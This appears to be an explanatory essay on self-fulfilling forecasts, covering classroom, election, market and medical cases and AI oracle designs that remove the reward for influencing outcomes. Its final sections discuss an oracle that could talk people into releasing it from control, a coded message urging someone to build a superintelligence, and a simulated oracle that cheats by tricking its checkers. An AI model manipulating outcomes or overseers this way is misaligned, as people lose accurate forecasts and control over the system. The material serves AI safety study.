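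Students might be harder to discourage than the founder, for three reasons. They already have test results and quiz scores, so they learn little from one more email, as Klenke and colleagues point out. In the German dropout experiment, the emails also told students where to get advice. Most importantly, a student who hears that she may fail statistics usually knows that studying would help, whereas the founder doesn't know whether working would help.

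In a closer test, researchers would randomly tell people with equal prospects in some long project that an AI gave them a low or a high chance of success. Normally the researchers would have to lie to half of them. They could avoid lying if announcing either forecast would make it true, as in the founder's case, but then they would be deliberately causing failures.

### What teachers expect of their pupils

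The founder's "5%" also did harm when it reached her investors and staff. The best-studied case of a forecast that affects someone through other people is a teacher's expectation of a pupil. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told primary school teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. The researchers had actually picked the names at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils had gained more IQ points than their classmates, mainly in the youngest classes.

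Rosenthal and others had trouble repeating the result. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that soon after the first study, Rosenthal tried again at a school in a different part of the country and found no benefit. It also cites a count by Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, in which only slightly more than a third of the replications found a statistically significant effect. That share is low for such a well-known effect, but well above the roughly one in twenty that chance alone would produce.

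Jussim and Harber reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are typically small. The effects may be more likely to fade than to build up over time. Teachers' expectations may also predict pupils' results mostly because they are accurate, which makes the self-fulfilling part easy to overestimate. Jussim and Harber thought powerful effects might still occur among pupils from stigmatised groups.

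Lee Jussim's book chapter *Teacher Expectations* puts most estimates of how much teachers' expectations affect pupils in ordinary classrooms between 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale where zero means no effect. The overall average is between 0.07 and 0.17. Small published studies tend to report larger effects, which Jussim attributes to random noise and to journals' reluctance to publish small studies that find nothing. It is unclear whether low expectations harm pupils more than high expectations help them. Jussim's own research found some of the largest benefits on record, while several other researchers found more harm.

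Suppose these figures are, very roughly, the slope of f. A pupil would score 60 if the teacher expected 60, but the teacher expects 50. With a slope of 0.2, the low expectation reduces the score by 2 points, to 58. If the teacher then expects 58, the next score is 59.6. The error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time, which fits Jussim and Harber's view that the effects tend to fade. A slope this low also means that only one forecast is self-consistent, so a teacher who keeps correcting her expectations ends up close to it.

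The founder's case is different because she makes a single decision with a sharp cut-off. A teacher sees new work from the pupil every week and can revise a bad forecast, but once the founder has closed her company, nobody will find out what it could have achieved.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Voters can't easily revise a decision to stay at home. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied how forecasts affect that decision, using a game with 1,171 players. Each player belonged to one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and a player gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's expected share of the vote and its probability of winning. The researchers had set both numbers at random.

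Players voted less when the outcome looked settled. A forecast 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. Forecasts of defeat and victory reduced voting by similar amounts. The expected share of the vote had no detectable effect. If paying a dollar to vote counts as effort, this randomised experiment shows that a forecast of failure can reduce effort.

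The players who gave up may have made the better decision. A vote cost $1 and winning was worth $4 more than losing, so voting was worthwhile only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. Players who saw a forecast of near-certain defeat could correctly infer that their effort would probably be wasted, as can a founder who is given a 5% chance of success because the company faces a real obstacle.

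If supporters of both sides stay at home in equal numbers, the forecast lowers turnout without changing who wins. f is then flat, even though many voters respond to the forecast. If one side pays more attention to the forecast, f is no longer flat. Westwood and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2016 US presidential election, when forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning and liberal audiences were more likely to see those numbers. She lost Michigan by 0.2% of the vote. If complacent Democrats made the difference, the forecasts of her victory were self-defeating, but a game played for a few dollars can't show that complacency decided the result.

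Probabilities may affect voters more than vote shares do because people misread probabilities. In a separate survey of 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described the same lead in two ways. Respondents shown a forecast of 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get about 56.5%. Those shown the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. An oracle that answers in probabilities could similarly make a close contest look hopeless.

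The turnout claim caused a public argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) describes in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The forecaster Nate Silver said that none of the evidence supported it. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Luxi Shen, agreed that people misread probabilities but had found no significant effect on whether 854 participants intended to vote. The researchers who ran the game replied that intentions are a poor measure of turnout, because saying you will vote takes no effort and 93% of their own survey respondents said they would. Gelman thought that Urminsky and Shen's result was too noisy to be evidence against an effect, and was unsure whether forecasts could swing an election.

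Urminsky pointed out more generally that forecasts tend to influence voters most in elections where that influence matters least, which limits the danger. In a close race, a probability forecast is near 50% and hardly misleads anyone. In a lopsided race it misleads people a lot, but an enormous number of them would have to stay home to change the result. A founder lacks this protection because her decision alone can determine whether the company survives.

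Field experiments in elections have produced mixed results. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. But *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness* (2024) describes an experiment in seven states in which callers told some voters that contests of a certain kind were decided by few votes, and told others that they were decided by many. Turnout was higher in the first group.

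The largest effect comes from places where the forecast was almost certain. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. Voting after the exit polls lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. People seem to respond more to a forecast when they have little reason to doubt it, and they would have very little reason to doubt a highly trusted oracle.

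### Trust and accuracy

Naito and Shirado's participants trusted an AI oracle to some extent before it had proved accurate. In part of Study 2, a chatbot spent eight exchanges asking people about their purchases and their attitude to luck, then described their personality and hinted that it knew what they would do next. The conversation had no effect on their choices, because the label "AI" was already enough to influence them. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, but people with warmer feelings towards it were not. Naito and Shirado expect that a system with a proven record might have a stronger effect.

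The forecasting systems that universities use are good but far from infallible. The models in the *FragSte 2.0* project correctly predicted whether students would graduate or drop out in about 71% of cases on the day they enrolled. The figure rose to 77% once the students had registered for exams and to 81% once the results were in. The project's models that used activity on the university's learning platform to predict who would leave after the first semester identified only 43% of those who did. Similar systems are common in American schools, where education departments have spent heavily on software that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out.

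According to *FragSte 2.0*, forecasts improve in later semesters partly because many of the students at risk have already left. A student therefore tends to get the most accurate forecast when she has the least time to act on it. An early forecast gives her more time, but it is 71% accurate, so she would be wrong to treat it as settled.

People may also trust the forecast they see most often instead of the most accurate one. In prediction markets, traders bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a comparison of these markets during the 2024 US elections. The market with the most public attention and the most money was the least accurate.

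### Forecasts that reach markets

Traders react to forecasts within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues recount that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%. Yields on US government bonds jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point, apparently because investors expected a Republican House to bring more inflation. Only the London bond market was open, it was one in the morning there, and little else was happening that could explain the jump. The mistaken forecast moved prices in both markets, though it couldn't change votes that people had already cast.

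A price that moves earlier in a campaign could affect the result. Nechepurenko argues that it would do so mainly through donors, party officials and journalists, since ordinary voters seem much less sensitive to market odds. Even if many donors privately doubt a candidate, each can keep giving while the others do. Once a public price drops, every donor knows that the others have seen it too. Similarly, after the founder's investors hear "5%", each knows that the others have heard it.

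The clearest example is President Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race. According to figures that Nechepurenko quotes, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of it at about 19% before his June debate with Donald Trump, 33% during the debate and roughly 50% by the next day. Biden withdrew in July. But the debate had alarmed donors and officials as well as traders, so he could have withdrawn even if nobody in the party had looked at the market. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the panic.

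Nechepurenko proposes an index to predict how strongly people will respond to a change in a betting market's price. It scores a price move by how long it lasts, how far traders agree on its direction and how many of them are behind it. After the debate, the price of a bet on Trump rose by 11 cents on the dollar, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by the same amount and stayed there. The assassination attempt scores about 0.68 and the debate about 0.15, which implies that donors and journalists should have responded more to the assassination attempt. The scores rest partly on assumed values, because data on how concentrated the trading was weren't available, and they don't measure how people actually responded.

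To show that a market influences events, a researcher would have to estimate how much the outcome would have changed at a different price, which is the slope of f. Showing that prices move before events isn't enough. Nechepurenko acknowledges that earlier research found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

The risk is probably greatest in markets with few traders, where a small sum can move the price a lot. Nechepurenko warns that such a move may carry no information and still affect anyone who takes it seriously. A market on whether one founder's company will survive would almost certainly have few traders. A rival who wanted her investors to leave could push the price down cheaply, and the investors could not easily tell that bet from an informed one.

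## Why a good accuracy record can hide the harm

Anyone deciding whether to trust an oracle is likely to ask how often it has been right. Hospitals ask this about models that forecast how patients will do. Doctors use these forecasts to decide whether to treat a patient, and a model can have a good accuracy record even when its use leads to deaths.

Suppose 100 seriously ill patients each have a 30% chance of surviving if doctors treat them and a 5% chance if they don't. Doctors have always treated everyone, so a model trained on the hospital's records correctly forecasts 30%. The treatment is scarce and has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to withhold it from patients whose forecast is below 40%. Now 5 of the 100 patients survive instead of 30. The hospital took a low chance of survival to mean that treatment would achieve little, but treatment made these patients six times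 as likely to live.

The hospital also has 100 healthier patients, who still receive treatment and have a 70% chance of survival with it. The staff check the model's discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the first two rows below.

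| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld below 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of survivors who had the higher forecast | 70 of 100 | 70 of 75 |
| Share of deaths that had the lower forecast | 70 of 100 | 95 of 125 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Survivors among the 200 patients | 100 | 75 |

The model gives the same forecasts as before, but both accuracy scores have improved. The gap in survival between the two groups has widened from 40 percentage points to 65, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors. The Brier loss has fallen because almost all the untreated patients die, so a low forecast is usually close to the outcome.

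### When harm improves discrimination

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They consider two groups of patients at a hospital that has treated either everyone or no one. The hospital then starts treating only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, while the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, does not fall after the change. This is an unusual sense of the term, since the model's predicted probabilities can still become inaccurate.

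They proved that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the forecast outcome less likely in either group. Using the model does harm if the new rule takes the treatment away from patients it was helping or gives it to patients it hurts. Both conditions hold whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone reserves a helpful treatment for patients who are expected to do well. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a hospital can't protect its patients by insisting on a more accurate one.

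Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It keeps the therapy for those with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would benefit. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

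A useful model can also look worse after a hospital adopts it. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% risk of heart attack for one group of 100 people and 5% for another 100, and doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 12%. Eight people avoid a heart attack, but the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer, so the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.61. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

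A change in the AUC can therefore mean different things, depending on what doctors did before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities.

| Patients treated under the new rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those forecast to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those forecast to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
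| Those forecast to do badly | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those forecast to do badly | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

They recommend this list only for retrospectively judging a model that a hospital introduced without a proper trial. The list assumes that there are two groups and that the previous policy treated everyone alike, which is true of few hospitals.

### What calibration shows

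A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance of survival survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if, for each group of patients, the treatment policy doesn't change or the treatment makes no difference. Therefore, if a model remains perfectly calibrated, its use has not changed how patients fare.

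A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the treatment example, because only 5% of the patients with a 30% forecast now survive. However, the useful heart attack model would fail the same check, because 12% of the patients with a 20% forecast have a heart attack. A loss of calibration shows only that something has changed. A fall in survival suggests the change was for the worse, though sicker patients or a new policy elsewhere in the hospital could also explain the fall.

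The usual response to a model that has lost its calibration is to retrain it on recent records, which would make matters worse here. The retrained model forecasts 5% survival, doctors go on withholding treatment, and 5% survive. This forecast is self-consistent, and the group's expected Brier loss drops to 0.0475. The new model would pass every later calibration check because its training data already reflect the harm from withholding treatment, and its forecasts don't change that policy.

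The hospital also wouldn't notice if the treatment got better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to decide who can have ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the records won't show it, because none of them receives it.

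### Forecasts after cardiac arrest

The best evidence from real patients concerns people who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors use brain scans, reflexes and other tests to forecast whether such a patient will recover. If the forecast is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, explain why those deaths can't show whether the forecast was right. Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor outlook, and five of them would have recovered with continued care. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, all 100 die, and the test has the same record as one that made no mistakes. Overly hopeful forecasts are easy to spot, because those patients stay on life support and may survive with severe brain damage. Doctors who see only this kind of mistake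 may become steadily more pessimistic.

An established test's errors can distort the measured accuracy of a new one, even when researchers hide the new test's results from doctors. If the established test wrongly predicts that a patient won't recover and doctors withdraw life support, the patient is likely to die. A new test that made the same mistake is then scored as correct, and one that rightly predicted recovery is scored as wrong.

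Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients could have recovered if doctors had not withdrawn life support or limited treatment. Of 2,391 patients at one American centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest when doctors may have held back some treatments. From these data alone, the recovery rate with full treatment could have been anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have.

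Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 cases in small groups and estimate each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% every expert reviewing the case did. The 64% figure reflects a low threshold, since a single estimate of 1% was enough to count a case. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 14% of cases, and the typical estimate was below 1%.

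The experts also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and gave most of them a better than even chance of recovery. They could evidently recognise a patient who was likely to wake up. But nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died, and the experts had learned to make such estimates in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistakes.

A stronger test is to follow patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. It excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support within the first four weeks. A year later, 33 patients had recovered well, including some for whom a single early test had pointed to a poor outcome. Five of the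 24 patients who lacked pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week recovered well, but none of the 16 patients with at least two bad results by the end of the second week did.

Zero recoveries among 16 patients is still statistically compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about one in five. The result is more convincing because larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was much less of a problem, also found no mistakes when two recommended tests agreed. However, the rule is cautious and identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

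Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. This makes it less likely that doctors had given up on many patients who would have recovered, but it doesn't rule that out, because the comparison assumes that patients with similar test results have similar prospects.

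The danger seems greatest when doctors decide early or on uncertain evidence. In the American study, a quarter of withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours of the arrest, while half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* describes a group of late wakers who made up a third of all good outcomes. In the first 48 hours, doctors could not have distinguished these patients by examination from those with irreversible brain damage. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a hospital where doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose outlook was still unclear.

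If doctors keep treating enough patients with given test results, researchers can estimate how often such patients recover. But they can't find out whether a particular patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would have lived with continued treatment. If doctors always withdraw life support from a certain kind of patient, researchers can only guess that group's recovery rate from other patients.

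### What is wrong with a forecast that makes itself true

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, ask what is wrong with such forecasts apart from the harm some of them do. They define a self-fulfilling prophecy by four elements:

- Credibility: someone treats the prediction as reliable enough to use.
- Employment: they act on it or plan around it.
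- Sensitivity: what they do can affect the outcome, or how people measure it.
- Realisation: the predicted outcome comes about because of this.

In the coma case, doctors trust the test and withdraw the life support the patient needs, and the patient dies. King and Mertens count this as self-fulfilling even if the patient would have died anyway, because the forecast still determined how the death came about. Biggs counts a forecast as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which would exclude that patient. The broader definition is useful here because doctors can't tell which patients would have lived, so they can't treat any of these deaths as confirming the forecast.

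King and Mertens trace most self-fulfilling prophecies to a "process mistake", in which people treat something as outside their influence when their own actions affect it. This mistake also leaves nobody clearly responsible, because the forecaster was only predicting and the person who used the forecast was only preparing for what seemed likely.

Their main objection is that self-fulfilling forecasts conceal errors. They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, unaware that a software fault has made them random. One captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas. The officers record more crime there because more of them are looking, so the forecasts appear to work. Another captain changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many. She soon sees that the forecasts don't match the crime figures and reports a problem. The first captain checks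 her results just as carefully, but the check can't reveal the fault. She comes to trust the forecasts more, and if the software learns from her crime figures, the error feeds into later forecasts.

This objection applies even when a forecast does no harm. Ten colleagues like to have lunch together and don't mind which of two equally good cafés they use. An app forecasts that they will go to the first café, so each goes there expecting to find the others. All four elements are present, and nobody is worse off. But if the colleagues think the app detected a preference they already had, they are making a process mistake. After a month of correct forecasts, they may trust the app more, although it could have picked the café at random.

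Even here something is wrong, but only in what the colleagues believe about the app. Their mistake does them no harm until they rely on the app for a question that their own behaviour doesn't settle, such as which café is safe for someone with a nut allergy. If they all understand that the forecast is just a way of agreeing where to meet, the mistake disappears, though King and Mertens would say that the forecast is then no longer a genuine prediction. Their account explains why a self-fulfilling forecast's success is poor evidence of its quality, but whether the forecast did harm depends on what would have happened without it.

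### Data that would expose the harm

The most direct method is to choose at random which doctors use the forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend doing this in a cluster randomised trial, which compares how patients fare under doctors with and without the model. In the treatment example, 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 37.5% under doctors with it. Detecting that difference would usually take about 250 patients in each group, or somewhat more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Researchers have to compare survival, because comparing AUCs would favour the harmful model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance instead.

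An easier method is to run the model but withhold its forecasts from doctors. An oracle can also be trained this way. If the hospital in the example did this while still treating everyone, 30 of the 100 patients would survive and the forecast would prove correct. This measures the model's accuracy under existing practice, but not how doctors will respond to the forecasts. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare these results with survival after doctors began using the forecasts.

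Withholding test results from doctors is also hard when patients need care. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of coma forecasts reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. A brain-wave recording used in a forecast might also reveal seizures that need treatment, so a doctor may have good reason to ask for it. When that happens, they advise removing the patient from the study's data. A trial can at least delay the decision to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, requires doctors to wait for a formal assessment at 72 hours before withdrawing life support merely because they presume a poor outcome. The specialist who makes that assessment gives no advice on withdrawal.

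A third approach is to estimate the outcome under each treatment. A model that reported "30% with treatment, 5% without" would have shown the doctors that treatment added 25 percentage points. If the healthier patients had a 65% chance without treatment, it would also have shown that they gained only 5 points, and that a hospital short of supplies should treat the sicker group first. Such estimates need large randomised trials of the treatment, or unusually complete records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances.

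Once doctors have stopped treating a group of patients altogether, its recent records can't be used to estimate how such patients would do with treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But those patients may be unusual, perhaps because they were younger or their families insisted on treatment. Giving less weight to influenced outcomes also leaves the least data on patients with the worst forecasts, where hidden mistakes are most likely.

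## Answering as if nobody would read the answer

Developers can train an oracle by hiding a random share of its answers and scoring only those, just as a hospital can test a model by keeping its forecasts from doctors. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the result a counterfactual oracle because it learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

### How hiding answers removes the reward for influence

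When the founder asks about her company, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The oracle produces an answer before anyone knows whether she will see it.
2. A random device determines whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small, say one in ten.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero, whatever happens to the company, and shuts down. Only then does the founder read the answer.
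4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see whether the company succeeds, then grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

An answer that the founder reads can change what happens to her company, but the oracle is scored only on answers hidden from her. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that the oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence events and the ability to do so.

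Only the baseline probability matters for the score, and it is the same whatever the oracle answers. Proper scoring rules assume this, so the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting the baseline honestly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the design as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and the oracle's reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it.

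Suppose the founder would keep working if she heard no forecast, so that her baseline is 60%. Under ordinary scoring, "5%" had the better expected loss because it made her quit. On a hidden round it can't make her quit, and the expected losses are

"5%": 0.24 + (0.05 − 0.6)² = 0.5425

"60%": 0.24.

The oracle therefore forecasts 60%. When she reads the forecast, she works, and her chance is 60%. The design also removes the reward for Armstrong's coded profit figure, because on a hidden round nobody would see the message and build a superintelligence.

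The automatic system has to be able to check the answer to each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers are useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the device hides an answer.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

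They assumed a much more dangerous oracle than one that discourages founders. It could persuade people to release it from their control if it were able to send the right message. A single "yes" is very unlikely to do that. But several short answers could add up to a dangerous message, so each answer has to be scored before anyone asks the next question. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), they can't safely get a 10-bit answer by asking two oracles for half each, unless they can check the first half separately.

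Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't help the founder. If it can answer only "success" or "failure" and scores a point for being right, it will answer "failure", because that comes true 95% of the time once she hears it, compared with 60% for "success".

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised that this design can produce self-fulfilling forecasts. They recommend using it for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The founder's question does not meet this condition. If she heard nothing, "success" would be the better answer, because it would be right 60% of the time and "failure" only 40%.

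The design has an advantage for questions that people can judge only after acting on the answer. If a funder asks which of several research projects is most promising, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's score then depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

### Armstrong's simulation of four designs

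In 2019 Armstrong compared these two designs with two others in a simulation. At each step an oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the simulation then produced an outcome that depended partly on the prediction. The oracle's loss was the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

Armstrong drew the response curve by hand to bring out different kinds of behaviour. It had self-consistent forecasts at −2 and 4. An oracle that kept correcting its errors would move towards 4 if it started nearby, but away from −2. The outcomes also varied at random, most after high forecasts and not at all after forecasts below −2.5. Armstrong added a tiny range around 2.5 where the forecast always came exactly true, to represent cheating, such as an answer that tricks the people who check it.

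The four oracles worked as follows.

- The "deluded" oracle took no account of its own influence. It began with a random forecast and afterwards forecast the average of all the outcomes it had seen.
- The low-bandwidth oracle could choose only from the eleven whole numbers. It spent 1,000 steps trying them out, then kept to the one with the lowest average loss.
- The high-bandwidth oracle did the same with 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart.
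- The counterfactual oracle averaged past outcomes too, but only from the one step in ten when the simulation hid its forecast. A hidden forecast had the same effect as a forecast of 0.

Armstrong ran the deluded and low-bandwidth oracles 1,000 times each, for 10,000 steps per run. The table shows where the oracles ended up and the average squared error of their forecasts after people reacted to those forecasts. The error for the counterfactual oracle is calculated from Armstrong's curve.

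| Oracle | Final forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 in 69.3% of runs | 16 |
| | −5, the lower limit, in 30.7% of runs | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 in 50.3% of runs | 1 |
| | −3 in 49.7% of runs | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 |

The deluded oracle did badly although it wasn't trying to influence anything. Its errors were smaller while it was learning than after it had settled. The split between 4 and −5 is about what the random starting points would produce, since three-tenths of the range lies below −2, where the curve pushes forecasts down. Without the limit at −5, those forecasts would have kept falling forever.

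The low-bandwidth oracle missed the cheat only because 2.5 wasn't on its list. The high-bandwidth oracle found it and then forecast only 2.5. The counterfactual oracle gained nothing from it, because a hidden forecast of 2.5 can't trick anyone. It settled quickly on 1, the average outcome when nobody sees a forecast. But when people did see "1", the average outcome was 2.

Armstrong designed the curve, so the percentages don't indicate how often real oracles would go wrong. But the simulation does show that ignoring one's influence is different from forecasting the baseline. The deluded oracle learned from outcomes its forecasts had affected, while the counterfactual oracle learned only from outcomes its forecasts hadn't affected.

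### When the answer describes a world the hearer has left

An earlier experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows the same gap between a hidden forecast and a published one. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. A company with a baseline profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where the forecast stayed hidden, but not in rounds where people read it.

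For a hesitant founder, the consequences can be worse than an inaccurate number. Suppose that without a forecast she would be as likely to quit as to work. Her baseline is then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325.

The oracle honestly forecasts a 32.5% chance of success. The founder takes this as her chance if she works, and since it is below her threshold of 35%, she quits, which lowers her chance to 5%. The oracle had no incentive to discourage her, but its forecast did so anyway. The same would happen to any founder who, without a forecast, was less than about 55% likely to work, and founders with that much doubt seem especially likely to consult an oracle.

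A counterfactual forecast can also become wrong by helping the person who reads it. For the coasting founder with the late deliveries, the baseline is 5%. If the oracle reports this along with the cause, she fixes the problem and raises her chance of success to 60%. The 5% forecast is then out of date, so a bank that relied on it would refuse her a loan she could probably repay, and she would need a new forecast to know her current chance.

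Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to this design because someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise that nobody will read it is false. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, Heitzig argues, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world".

Whether that matters depends on why the founder is asking. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its forecasts to be self-defeating. For that purpose, the oracle should report the baseline. Heitzig's objection is much stronger when the founder wants to know her chances now that she and her investors have heard the forecast.

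*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a way to answer that question. The predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible answer. If several answers would be self-consistent, a separate program chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If no answer would be self-consistent, the program can choose the one that comes closest. For the founder, a rule against causing needless failures would select "60%" over "5%", but somebody has to write that rule. Heitzig would rather remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of values.

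Adding "assume nobody will read this" to a question may not get a counterfactual forecast from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar request, for a model trained on data up to 2022 to suppose that a nuclear war happened in 2020. The training data contains plenty of evidence that it didn't. The model might treat the question as a hypothetical, but it might also answer as if the world were fictional or somebody had tampered with the evidence. Training on hidden answers avoids this problem because nobody actually reads them.

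### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if the founder can get a forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and account for the second oracle's influence in its own answer.

Suppose two companies sell counterfactual oracles, the founder consults both, and each company hides one answer in ten using its own random device. Both oracles have somehow started out forecasting failure. When one oracle's answer is hidden, she still reads the other's nine times out of ten, and quits. Her chance of success on those rounds is

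0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105.

Each oracle therefore learns to forecast 10.5%. She also quits when she reads that forecast, so both forecasts keep matching the results of their hidden rounds, even though her baseline is 60%. If the oracles had started at 60%, they would have stayed there.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's. They keep adjusting to each other and can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

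The two companies could solve this by sharing a random device that hides both answers in the same rounds. The founder would then hear nothing in those rounds, and both oracles would learn to forecast 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* identified the lack of such coordination as the source of the problem. Rival companies might agree to coordinate, but they would have to include every oracle the founder might consult.

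A single oracle can have this problem too. Rubi and Johannes expect that people who don't get an answer will ask again in different words. If the founder gets no answer on Monday and reads "60%" on Tuesday, Monday's hidden round no longer shows what happens without a forecast. To prevent this, the developers would have to refuse to answer related questions from her until they knew her company's fate.

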